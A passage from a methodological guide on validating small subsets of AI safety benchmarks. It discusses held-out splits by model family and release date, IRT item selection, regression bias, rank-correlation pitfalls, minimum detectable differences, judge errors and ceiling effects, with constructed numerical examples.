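Without step 5, a high ρ may only mean that the suite is repetitive and almost any subset would work. The random subsets should also go through the same estimator as the chosen one, or the comparison mixes the effects of the items and the formula. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew 100 random sets at each size, with the same number of items from each benchmark as the chosen test, and used the same formula to estimate the full score.

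Step 2 is easy to break by accident. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped the items on which all models agreed before they divided the models, so the test group's answers influenced which items stayed. A model that arrives later has no such influence. The effect on their figures is probably small, since they dropped few items. A similar problem arises if an evaluator tries eight methods at ten subset sizes and reports the combination that does best on the test group. An unbiased figure then requires a third group of models that is not used until the method and size are final.

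The held-out test also does not capture variation between runs, because the subset results and the full result come from the same recorded answers. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried the same models again, a median of 2.8% of the results changed on Do-Not-Answer, which a classifier scores, and 25% on TruthfulQA, which they scored by text similarity. An evaluator who compares a new subset run with an old full run should therefore expect larger errors than in the held-out test.

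### One random subset or many

Averaging over 100 random subsets gives a fair comparison, but an evaluator who decides on a random subset will use just one. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, studied how much that one draw can matter. Most random subsets had small errors and a few had much larger ones, because models tend to fail the same items. If a draw happens to contain too many easy items, nearly every model looks better than it is. For a suite much larger than the subset, the typical size of this common shift is

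shift = (σ/√*n*) × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*)

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, *n* is the number of items drawn, *M* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between two models' results. Take 20 models that each fail 10% of the items (σ = 0.3), a draw of 100 items and a correlation of 0.4, all constructed values. The shift is 0.03 × √0.43, or about 2.0 percentage points, so about one draw in twenty would move the average failure rate by 3.9 points or more. With 1,000 models the shift would still be 1.9 points. Adding models doesn't remove it, since they all answer the same unlucky items.

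A score shift shared by a group of models does little harm to their ranking, but it can push the whole group below a pass threshold. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk with a method called BestRand. It runs a few inexpensive "probe" models on a larger pool of items, draws many candidate subsets from the pool, and keeps the one whose average results for the probes are closest to the pool's. With a tenth of the items, BestRand had an average error of 2.67 points on 44 text benchmarks, compared with 3.17 for a single random draw. On ten agent benchmarks, the errors were 4.82 and 5.48 points. The improvement is modest, but the method needs only a few models' answers.

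### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues ran held-out tests on their six safety benchmarks, each with 29 to 82 models. They held out 10 models at a time and averaged ρ over 70 to 100 splits. The table gives results for the smallest subset size they tried at which adaptive selection reached a ρ of 0.90, or for the largest size in the case of SafetyBench, where it never reached 0.90. The fixed subset is the one they built using Marginal Fisher Information.

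| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed IRT subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

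The 99.9% saving in the abstract comes from the AIR-Bench result. However, with 38 items, random selection reached 0.93 and adaptive selection reached 0.94. Testing on 38 random items still skips 99.3% of the benchmark. Most of the saving is possible because AIR-Bench is repetitive, and careful selection saves about 30 more prompts per model.

The advantage of chosen items over random ones persisted at larger subset sizes on Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile dialogues written by people. In that set, 67 of the 77 models had failure rates below 5%. A model that fails 2% of the items will fail about one of 51 random items, as will many other models, so a random subset leaves many models nearly tied. With 260 items, random selection was still slightly behind, at 0.96 against 0.97. On HarmBench, only 19 models had failure rates below 5%, which may be why 17 random items ranked the models as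 well as 17 chosen ones.

Adaptive selection failed most clearly on SafetyBench, where it had not reached 0.90 at 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556. With only 19 items, the IRT methods did better, at about 0.71 compared with 0.46 for random selection. A random sample must approach the full result as it grows, because it eventually includes every item. An ability estimate gives more weight to items with high discrimination, so if the discrimination values are wrong, adding items may not correct the ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues held out 10 of 29 models, which left 19 for estimating two properties of each of 11,435 items. The small number of models can't be the whole explanation, since adaptive selection worked better on WMDP (Bio) with equally few.

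Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, used 20 random divisions of their larger collection of up to 192 models, with three quarters in the building group. Their main measure was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so gives large errors extra weight. These are the results for the three fixed tests of 25 items:

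| What the test measures | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | ρ, chosen items | ρ, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

All three chosen tests beat random ones, but for contextual harm the difference is too small to matter much in practice. The truthfulness ranking improved a lot but remained the least accurate of the three.

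For single benchmarks, about ten adaptively selected items were enough to rank the models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a ρ of 0.92 to 0.94, and the error in the estimated score was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 items, and by 50 items it was gone on five of the eight benchmarks. It lasted longer for a composite of all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones. The fixed test for the composite did better than random selection from 10 to 50 items and worse after that.

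In many of these comparisons, good selection saves an evaluator a few dozen prompts per model. That saving is negligible when each prompt is a single question to a chat model. It would matter much more in agent tests, but neither study included any.

Averages over many divisions can also look more certain than they are. With 29 models and 10 held out, each model is in the test group about a third of the time, so 100 divisions all reuse the same 29 models. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single division, but it doesn't show how well the subset works for models unlike those 29.

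### How well item estimates hold up

IRT selection relies on item discrimination, which may not carry over to other models. In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the top 25 items on AdvBench kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

Luck alone can produce losses of this size. In a constructed example, 1,000 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an evaluator picks the 25 items with the highest estimates, those estimates will average about 2.2. On a second group of models, the same items would average about 1, less than half the original estimate.

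Inflated discriminations also make a short test look more precise than it is. When the items' difficulty suits the model, the standard error of the model's estimated ability is inversely proportional to the items' discrimination. If the items keep 28% of their estimated discrimination, the true standard error is about 3.6 times the computed one, and if they keep 68%, it is about 1.5 times. These multiples are rough, and discriminations fitted to all the models would be more stable than those fitted to half of them.

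Spagliardi and colleagues also used priors, but they had at most 72 models left for fitting after holding out ten. They checked that the fitted IRT model reproduces how often models fail each item, but they used the same models for this check as for fitting. They warn that difficulty and discrimination are specific to the group of models, not fixed properties of the items. Evaluators can make the split-half check stricter by putting older models in one half and newer ones in the other.

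### New models that differ from the old ones

Randomly dividing the models into one group for building the subset and another for testing it usually puts close relatives in both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. If one of them is in the test group, about 26 of the other 35 are in the building group. GPT-4o mini is listed twice, once under its general name and once under a dated one. A model from a new developer will have no close relatives in the building group, and the next Qwen model will have only older ones.

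Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the two groups differ. They compared 11 methods on 19 capability benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and 50 items per target model. For *interpolation*, they divided the models at random. For *extrapolation*, they built on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, which is closer to the position of a developer with an improved model. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

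| Method, with 50 items | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain mean | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted mean | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, regression had an error more than a third lower than that of the plain mean. When the target models were stronger, its error was about three times that of the plain mean. An evaluator who had tested the methods only on a random split of the models would have chosen regression, one of the worst methods for the next model.

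An alternative is to draw more items at random and average the results. Zhang and colleagues write that this plain mean beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even among similar models, but their averages support this only for stronger targets. Among similar models, the mean of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 points for regression with 50 items.

Part of the reason for regression's failure is that it pulls estimates towards the average of the reference models. In a constructed safety example, the reference models have an average failure rate of 30% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a subset of 50 random items adds a sampling error of about 6.5 points. With so much noise, the best straight-line formula is

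estimate = 30% + 0.46 × (subset result − 30%)

The formula works very well for a new model with a failure rate near 30%, because it reduces the sampling error from 6.5 points to 3.0. A much safer model with a true failure rate of 10% will fail about 10% of the subset, but the formula turns that into 21%. It would also make an unusually unsafe model look safer than it is.

Larger subsets have less sampling error, so this pull should weaken as items are added. Yet with 200 items, regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain mean. The weights on individual items are probably the larger problem. If all reference models got the same result on an item, ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, because the item doesn't help predict differences among them. A stronger model then gets no credit for solving problems that every reference model failed.

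On a safety suite, the same arithmetic would hide new failures. In another constructed example, all reference models pass 800 of 1,000 items, and a new model fails 100 of those 800. A random subset of 50 items would include about 40 of the 800, and the new model would fail about 5 of those 40. These failures raise the plain mean failure rate by 10 points, as on the full suite, but don't change the regression estimate.

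The plain mean uses no reference models, so it was about equally accurate in both settings. AIPW uses them, but because of its correction, poor predictions mainly reduce its precision. Its error was 30% lower than the plain mean's among similar models and 13% lower with stronger ones. With 200 items and stronger targets, its error was only 2% lower.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target model was to the reference models. For a pair of models, the measure is

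similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each fail 10% of the items independently would get the same result on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.67. A target's similarity is its average over all reference models. Nearly every method except the plain mean had larger errors on less similar targets. On the image benchmark ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than the plain mean with 100, but not for the least similar models. An evaluator can compute a target's similarity from the subset's results alone. If it is well below what is usual among the reference models, the evaluator has reason to distrust a regression estimate.

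All of this evidence concerns errors in scores on capability benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues did not measure rankings, and a formula that pulls every strong model's score towards the average may still rank those models correctly. Safety also has no exact counterpart to "stronger", because a new model can be safer than its predecessors or, after further training for another purpose, less safe. But both causes of error can arise whenever a new model behaves unlike the old ones, so an evaluator should expect them on a safety suite until a test shows otherwise.

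### Splits by family and release date

No study of safety benchmarks appears to have split its models by developer or release date. The two IRT studies split theirs at random, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that their results do not show that the same items will remain informative for future models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, cautions that methods built on past models' results may lose their advantage when new models are much better.

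Safety researchers can copy test designs from research on capability benchmarks. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, held out one family of models at a time, such as all versions of Llama, and predicted its scores from models of other families. They used 95 models and four tasks from HELM-Lite, and repeated each test 1,024 times. Their method places models on a map according to how similar their answers are, then uses regression to predict scores from the positions.

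On legal questions, the method's average error was 5.1 points with 16 questions, against 9.6 for the plain mean. On mathematics with 64 questions, the plain mean was more accurate, with an error of 3.9 points against 7.0 for the method. The study also included a baseline that few others report, which predicts the new model's score from the average of the reference models without running the new model. Its error on the legal questions was 9.3 points, slightly lower than that of the plain mean over 16 questions.

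Helm and colleagues consider their test conservative, since in practice the reference models often include relatives of the new model. The test is less conservative for a new generation of models, because the reference group can still contain models that are newer and better than the family in the test group. Models should also be grouped by base model, because grouping by developer is not enough to separate families. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list includes Llama-based models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek, so holding out only Meta's own models would leave close relatives in the building group.

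Splitting models by release date is closest to real use. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which selects whole benchmarks rather than items, uses older models to make the selection and predicts the scores of models released later. It compares the result with random splits of the same models into groups of the same sizes. Without this control, an evaluator can't tell whether a large error occurs because the predicted models are newer or because too few models were used to make the selection.

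*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents by choosing a subset from past runs and testing it only on later ones. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, BestRand's average error was 21.8% lower than that of competing methods when the test models differed in score range, family or release date. This suggests that a well-balanced random subset stays more accurate when the models change than one that depends heavily on past results.

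Suppose an evaluator has 60 models, builds the subset from 45 of them, and uses it to estimate the full-suite scores of the other 15. When the evaluator splits the models at random, the error averages 2 points across repeated splits. When the evaluator builds the subset from the 45 oldest models and tests it on the 15 newest, the average error is 5 points, so testing on newer models adds 3 points. The evaluator should then check the direction of the errors. If all 15 estimates are too high by about the same amount, the subset is still good enough for ranking the new models.

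### Which splits to use

| Split | Building group | Test group | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random three quarters of the models | The rest | The best case, as a control |
| Family | All families but one | The remaining family, each in turn | A model from an unfamiliar developer |
| Release date | Models released before a cutoff | Models released after it | The next release |
| Failure rate | The less safe half, then the safer half | The safest 30%, then the least safe 30% | A model outside the range seen so far |
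| Own versions | Other models and early checkpoints | Later checkpoints | One model during training |

An evaluator should always run the random split, then the split that matches the planned use. A public leaderboard needs the family and date splits because its next entry could come from anyone. A team that follows one model through training can rely mainly on the split by that model's versions, as long as the training method stays the same.

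The failure-rate split matters most, in both directions, before a release decision. Zhang and colleagues tested only targets that were better than the reference models, but for safety the more dangerous error is to give a model that is less safe than all its predecessors an estimate close to their average.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their full results, so an evaluator with no data of their own could hold out all the Qwen models and the models built on them, choose items using the remaining models' results, and test the subset on the held-out models.

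A small collection may have only five or six models after the date cutoff. An average over so few is unreliable, so the evaluator should list each model's error and judge the subset by the largest. The evaluator should also test the random subsets on every split. If the chosen subset beats them only on random splits, its advantage depends on having close relatives of the test models among the models used to build it. The evaluator should then use a random or stratified draw, with the plain mean (weighted by group if necessary) as the estimate, and use the resources saved by the simpler method to run more items.

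## Reading the agreement between two rankings

Studies of small subsets usually summarize a held-out test with one number, the rank correlation between the models' order on the subset and their order on the full suite. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The two common versions, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, weight ranking errors differently.

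### How ρ and τ work

To compute ρ, the evaluator ranks the *n* models from safest to least safe on the full suite, and again on the subset. Each model's *d* is the difference between its two ranks. If no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Kendall's τ counts pairs. With *n* models there are *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that the subset puts in the same order as the full suite and *D* the number that it reverses, then

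τ = (*C* − *D*)/*N*

In the four-model example of the previous section, the random subset swapped two neighbouring pairs. Each model moved one place, so Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Two of the six pairs were reversed and four kept their order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. For the same mistakes, τ is usually lower than ρ, so a τ of 0.90 indicates closer agreement than a ρ of 0.90.

Without ties, τ equals 1 − 2*D*/*N*, so an evaluator can calculate the number of reversed pairs from it. A τ of 0.90 means that the subset reverses 5% of the pairs. ρ has no such simple interpretation because it depends on the sum of the squared displacements. One model that moves eight places adds 64 to that sum, while eight models that each move one place add 8 in total.

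Ties are common on small safety subsets, where several models may have no failures. For ρ, the evaluator gives tied models the average of the ranks they share and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. For τ, the usual correction (τ-b) divides *C* − *D* by √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)), where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. The shortcut 1 − 2*D*/*N* is misleading when models tie. If every model passes every item in the subset, *D* is 0 and the shortcut gives 1, even though the subset has not ordered the models.

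High agreement on held-out models is evidence that, for models like those in the test, the subset ranks clearly different models in roughly the same order as the full suite. That is enough to decide which of 20 candidates to examine first, but most other conclusions need evidence beyond the rank correlation ρ.

### One badly misplaced model

In a constructed example with 20 models, the first 19 fail 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 19% of the items in the full suite, and the last fails 40%. The subset gives exact failure rates for the first 19, but it contains few of the items that the last model fails, so it puts that model's failure rate at 11.5%. The worst model therefore ranks 12th instead of 20th, and the eight models that belong in places 12 to 19 each move down one place.

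The sum of squared displacements is 8² + 8 × 1² = 72, so ρ = 1 − 432/7,980 = 0.946. Eight of 190 pairs are reversed, so τ = 0.916. Both values would usually be read as strong agreement, even though the subset makes by far the least safe model look average. The error is even easier to miss with more models. If the worst of 100 models lands in 60th place and the rest keep their order, ρ is 0.990.

This kind of mistake is quite plausible in safety testing, because a model may have one severe weakness that its predecessors lacked, and an evaluator who chose the items from the predecessors' results had no reason to include any that test for it.

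### Ranks ignore the level

ρ and τ are both exactly 1 if a subset halves every model's failure rate, adds ten points to each, or compresses them all into a narrow range, because the models stay in the same order. With a limit of 5%, a model that fails 8% of the full suite would pass on the subset that halves the rates, where it fails only 4%.

### A wide range of models

ρ also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Suppose that 20 models come in ten pairs. The two models in a pair differ by 0.2 percentage points, and one pair is about 4 points from the next. The subset always tells the pairs apart but orders the two models within a pair by pure chance. If five of the ten pairs come out reversed, ρ is 0.992 and τ is 0.947. Even if all ten do, ρ is still 0.985.

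A developer choosing between two checkpoints, or two versions of a safety prompt, is usually comparing models as close as the two in a pair. The subset in the example is useless for that decision, and its ρ doesn't show this.

ρ can change a great deal with the spread of the models' failure rates, even if the quality of the subset stays the same. If rates and errors are normally distributed and the subset's estimates have a typical error of 4 points, ρ will be about 0.96 when the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, but about 0.58 when the standard deviation is 3 points. An evaluator who validates a subset on everything from small open models to the newest commercial ones, and then uses it on five candidates from the same laboratory, will probably see much worse agreement than the published figure.

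### The smallest difference that a subset can detect

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, which became an oral paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, replace the single correlation with a more practical question: how far apart do two models have to be before a subset orders them reliably? Their procedure is simple:

1. For every pair of target models, compute the difference in accuracy on the full benchmark.
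2. Group the pairs by this difference, in steps of half a point.
3. In each group, find the share of pairs that the subset orders in the same way as the full benchmark.
4. Report the smallest difference at which this share reaches 80%.

They call the result the Minimum Detectable Ability Difference (MDAD), and lower is better. A subset with an MDAD of 5 correctly orders at least 80% of the pairs that are 5 points apart. The 80% threshold is a statistical convention for planning experiments. The subset can still get up to one pair in five wrong, and a stricter threshold gives a larger MDAD.

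Yauney and colleagues tested six methods for choosing a subset on four capability benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. Four of the methods choose items from earlier results, including Anchor Points and a version of tinyBenchmarks that clusters items by their IRT properties. The other two use plain and stratified random sampling. The researchers had results from at least 366 models per benchmark. In each of 50 trials, they typically used 300 random models to choose the items and 50 others to test the subset.

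| Items | Benchmark | Random draw | tinyBenchmarks | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MMLU | 20 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 50 | MMLU-Pro | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | MMLU-Pro | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 250 | MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |

With ten items, even the best method had an MDAD of 3.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and about 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. (The abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard, but the detailed results give 6.) When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method ranked them correctly with ten items more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 500 items, many methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time.

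Random selection matched careful selection at about 250 items on the three larger benchmarks and at 200 on GPQA. This fits the held-out results on safety benchmarks, where the advantage of chosen items usually shrank as the subset grew. So careful selection helped most with small subsets, which could distinguish only models that were far apart.

Anchor Points had the lowest MDADs at the smallest subset sizes but improved little as the subsets grew, and with 1,000 items it was the worst of the six methods. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the method's 1,000 clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half of the benchmark, so a few of the chosen items had to represent a great many others. For all the methods, going from 10 reference models to 300 also helped little, and it lowered the MDAD less than running more items did.

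The MDAD can provide information that τ doesn't. Ten items chosen by Anchor Points had a τ of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, but the MDAD was about 6 points on both. The spread in the models' accuracy probably explains most of the difference in τ. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so GPQA had many more pairs of models with similar accuracy that the subset could rank in the wrong order.

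Yauney and colleagues also looked at 32 models trained to follow instructions, each with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 10 or 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, so none could reliably order the 51% of model pairs that were no more than 5 points apart. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to order reliably.

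It is easier to identify the best model in such a group than to rank the others. With 25 items, about two thirds of the top model's comparisons were with models that differed from it by more than the MDAD, but for a model in the middle the share was only a third. A subset should therefore be better at identifying the best and worst models than at ordering those in the middle, provided it contains the items on which these extreme models stand out.

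These figures do not carry over directly to safety suites, where failure rates are often close to zero. Rare failures produce less sampling error. If two models fail 2% and 4% of a large suite, and their failures are independent, a subset of 250 random items will put them in the right order about 88% of the time, compared with about 66% for models that fail 52% and 54%. But the differences between safe models are also smaller, and a gap of half a point may matter if the failures are serious. Evaluators should therefore compute the measure on their own suite, using failure rates in place of accuracy. The trials also divided the models at random, so a new generation of models may need larger differences than the table shows.

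### How certain a reported ρ is

Evaluators often estimate ρ from very few models. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten at a time. A rough confidence interval for a single test of this kind uses Fisher's transformation, which turns the correlation into a quantity with a nearly constant standard error:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3)

For ρ = 0.90 and *n* = 10, *z* is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.73 to 2.21, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.62 and 0.98. Ten models are therefore too few to show whether the subset is a poor substitute for the full suite or nearly as good. The formula was made for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for ranks, but it is accurate enough to support this conclusion. With 50 models, the interval for ρ would be 0.83 to 0.94.

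Averaging over many random splits removes the luck of drawing one particular group of ten, but splits that reuse the same models are not independent tests. If 100 splits were independent, the interval around 0.90 would shrink to about 0.88 to 0.91. With only 29 models, as on two of the six safety benchmarks, the average can't be much more informative than one test on all 29, which has an interval of about 0.80 to 0.95. Even that interval is too narrow when several of the models are closely related.

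The average also hides the variation between splits. An evaluator with ten new models will get a result like that of one split, not the mean of 100, so it helps to publish the lowest ρ, or the value that 95% of the splits exceeded, next to the mean.

### Rankings that agree with each other but not with the full suite

An evaluator can test a random or partly random selection method by repeating it and checking whether the resulting rankings agree. This measures repeatability, not agreement with the full suite. Kjorvezir and colleagues measured both in their study of maximum independent sets. They ran the two solvers that use randomness with five random seeds each and compared each solver's five rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement.

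*W* was at least 0.90 in 99.2% of these configurations. Yet among all 2,563 configurations, 409 (about 16%) had a ρ below 0.95 with the full benchmark. The most extreme case that Kjorvezir and colleagues illustrate is on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, where *W* was 0.972 and ρ was 0.820. The five seeds produced nearly the same ranking, but it differed from the full benchmark's. Kjorvezir and colleagues explain that the selection concentrated on a limited part of the benchmark's tasks. Repeating a selection with the same bias will give the same biased result.

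Their results only weakly support their view that such a difference corrects the full benchmark. If near-duplicates distorted the full ranking, removing them should change it, but at the threshold they recommend the average ρ was still 0.992. About 85% of the low values came from the two settings that kept the fewest prompts, on average 70 and 118. Loss of information in very small subsets explains that pattern at least as well as the correction of a bias. Showing that the new ranking is better would require outside evidence about the models, such as their results on a fresh set of prompts.

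### A shared scorer

In nearly all of these tests, the same scorer produces both rankings. On four of their benchmarks, for instance, Spagliardi and colleagues use the same language-model judge's labels for the subset and the full benchmark. Any systematic mistakes by the judge affect both rankings.

Suppose model P fails 8% of the items and model Q fails 6%. P tends to open its harmful answers with a warning, which makes the judge miss half of them. On the full suite, P appears to fail 4% and Q 6%, and a good subset gives about the same figures. The two rankings agree perfectly, but both wrongly place P as the safer model. Agreement with the full suite can only show that the subset reproduces the full suite's scored results, so the evaluator has to check the judge separately.

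### Models near the ceiling

When most models score near the maximum, the benchmark has a ceiling effect, and the ranking depends on very few answers. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models have safety scores (shares of safe answers) above 0.95, so each of them failed at most 49 of the 1,000 items. The number of failed items can take only 50 values, from 0 to 49, so some of the 67 models must tie.

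Spagliardi and colleagues claim that IRT still separates these models. The models' estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart. Those two scores correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure, or failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1%, with standard errors of about 0.6 and 0.1 percentage points. The failure rates already show that these models differ. IRT mostly stretches the top of the scale, as would taking the logarithm of the odds of a safe answer, which rises from 3.1 to 6.9 between the two scores.

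A harder test is whether IRT can separate a model with one failure from a model with three. Here is a constructed benchmark of 1,000 identical items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1.1, scored with the same standard normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues use:

| Failures | Safety score | Estimated ability θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.05 | 0.35 |
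| 3 | 0.997 | 5.82 | 0.32 |
| 43 | 0.957 | 4.11 | 0.15 |

The first two models are 0.23 apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.48, so their order is very uncertain. If two answers changed on another run, or the judge labelled them differently, the models could tie, and three such changes could reverse their order. With real items, IRT scores also depend on *which* items a model failed, so they can break a tie between two models with the same number of failures. But the order then depends on the estimated discrimination of one or two items, and such estimates often shrink when they are refitted on other models.

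The prior strongly influences estimates at the top as well. It pulls every estimate towards 0. Under the formula that Spagliardi and colleagues use, when each failure is weighted by its item's discrimination, the total that the IRT model predicts exceeds the observed total by exactly θ. In the first row of the table, the IRT model predicts about seven failures, but only one occurred. The exact position of a very safe model thus depends on the prior and the fitted item properties at least as much as on that model's responses.

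Their held-out tests can't confirm the finer ranking either, because they compare the subset's result with the ordinary safety score on the full benchmark, where the top models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A better test would give the nearly tied models several hundred new, harder items. If the models with higher estimated ability then fail less often, the finer ranking contains real information. The problem does not affect every benchmark. No model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or WMDP (Bio).

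### A 40-task version of an agent benchmark

A recent agent benchmark shows that the same subset can look very different depending on which figure one reads. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model works in a small team. Its 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, including two that concern safety, which are reporting misconduct and resisting a teammate who pushes for an unsafe shortcut. The paper also offers a Lite subset of 40 tasks, five for each aspect, for users who need a cheaper check. A greedy search selected these tasks by repeatedly adding the one that best reproduced the full score.

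The comparison between the Lite subset and the full suite covered 24 entries, which were 18 models and a second run of six of them with more reasoning effort. The Lite subset needs 17% of the full suite's runs. The two rankings had a τ of 0.95, which means about 7 of the 276 pairs were reversed, and a ρ of 0.99. Lite scores differed from full-suite scores by an average of 2.3 points out of 100.

The largest error was 9.8 points, which would drop the leading entry from first place to seventh if it lowered that entry's score and the other scores stayed the same. The entries in fourth to sixth place are within 0.3 points of one another, so an average error of 2.3 points is far too large to determine their order.

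These figures also come from the entries that guided the choice of tasks. When Wu and colleagues chose the subset using half of the entries and tested it on the other half, repeating this 40 times, τ was 0.90 and the average error was 3.4 points. Random subsets with the same number of tasks per aspect had a τ of 0.88 and an error of 3.7 points. So most of the agreement comes from having 40 balanced tasks and a wide range of models, with overall scores from 19 to 82, and only a little comes from searching for the best subset. Even the held-out figures may overstate the agreement, because two runs of the same model can fall in different halves.

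The overall ranking has another weakness for safety. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests in both safety aspects, so nearly all of the differences in safety scores come from the other six models. The Lite subset runs five tasks three times each per aspect, which gives 15 results, so a single failure changes a model's score on that aspect by 6.7 points. A ρ of 0.99 for the overall score is therefore very weak evidence that the subset can show which of these models is better at refusing an unsafe request.

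Wu and colleagues offer the Lite subset as a faster check but keep the full set as the standard for their leaderboard. That seems the right decision despite the high correlation, because the errors reach 9.8 points.

### What to report beside ρ

Three additional figures make most of these problems visible, and an evaluator can compute all of them from the results of the held-out test.

*Score error* is the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates. The evaluator should report its average size, largest value and direction, because errors that make a model look safer are usually more dangerous. *Pairwise error by gap* is the share of model pairs that the subset reverses or leaves tied, reported separately for small and large differences on the full suite. *Largest displacement* is the most places any model moves between the two rankings, reported with that model's name.

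The table applies them to two constructed subsets. Subset A, from earlier, ranks the worst of 20 models 12th. Subset B covers the same 20 models but swaps the results of eight separate pairs of neighbours, where the two models in each pair are 1 point apart.

| | Subset A | Subset B |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| Average score error | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
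| Largest score error | 28.5 points | 1 point |
| Wrong pairs, 1 point apart | 0 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Wrong pairs, 2 to 18 points apart | 0 of 153 | 0 of 153 |
| Wrong pairs, over 20 points apart | 8 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Largest displacement | 8 places | 1 place |

τ is identical for the two subsets, and the average score errors are not far apart. But subset B only confuses models that are nearly equal, while subset A reverses pairs more than 20 points apart and would let the most dangerous model through a screening that examines the worst five.

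The evaluator should choose the gaps before seeing the results, based on the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a developer would reject a new version because its failure rate is 2 points higher than the old one's, the important figure is the error rate for pairs about 2 points apart, even if the error rates for other gaps are low.

Ten held-out models give only 45 pairs, so a narrow group may contain two or three. The evaluator can use wider groups and combine pairs from many splits, but should state how many different models the pairs come from. One unusual model can account for every error in a group, as it does for subset A.

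## Deciding pass or fail from a small subset

An evaluator passes a model only if its failure rate is within the limit for every kind of harm. For example, a hypothetical suite might have 4,000 items, with 500 in each of eight categories and a limit of 2% per category. Model R fails 5 items in each category, or 40 in total. Model S also fails 40 items, but all of them are requests for help with weapons. Both models fail 1% of the suite, so they tie in a ranking by overall failure rate. R is within the limit in every category, but S exceeds it by failing 8% of the weapons items.

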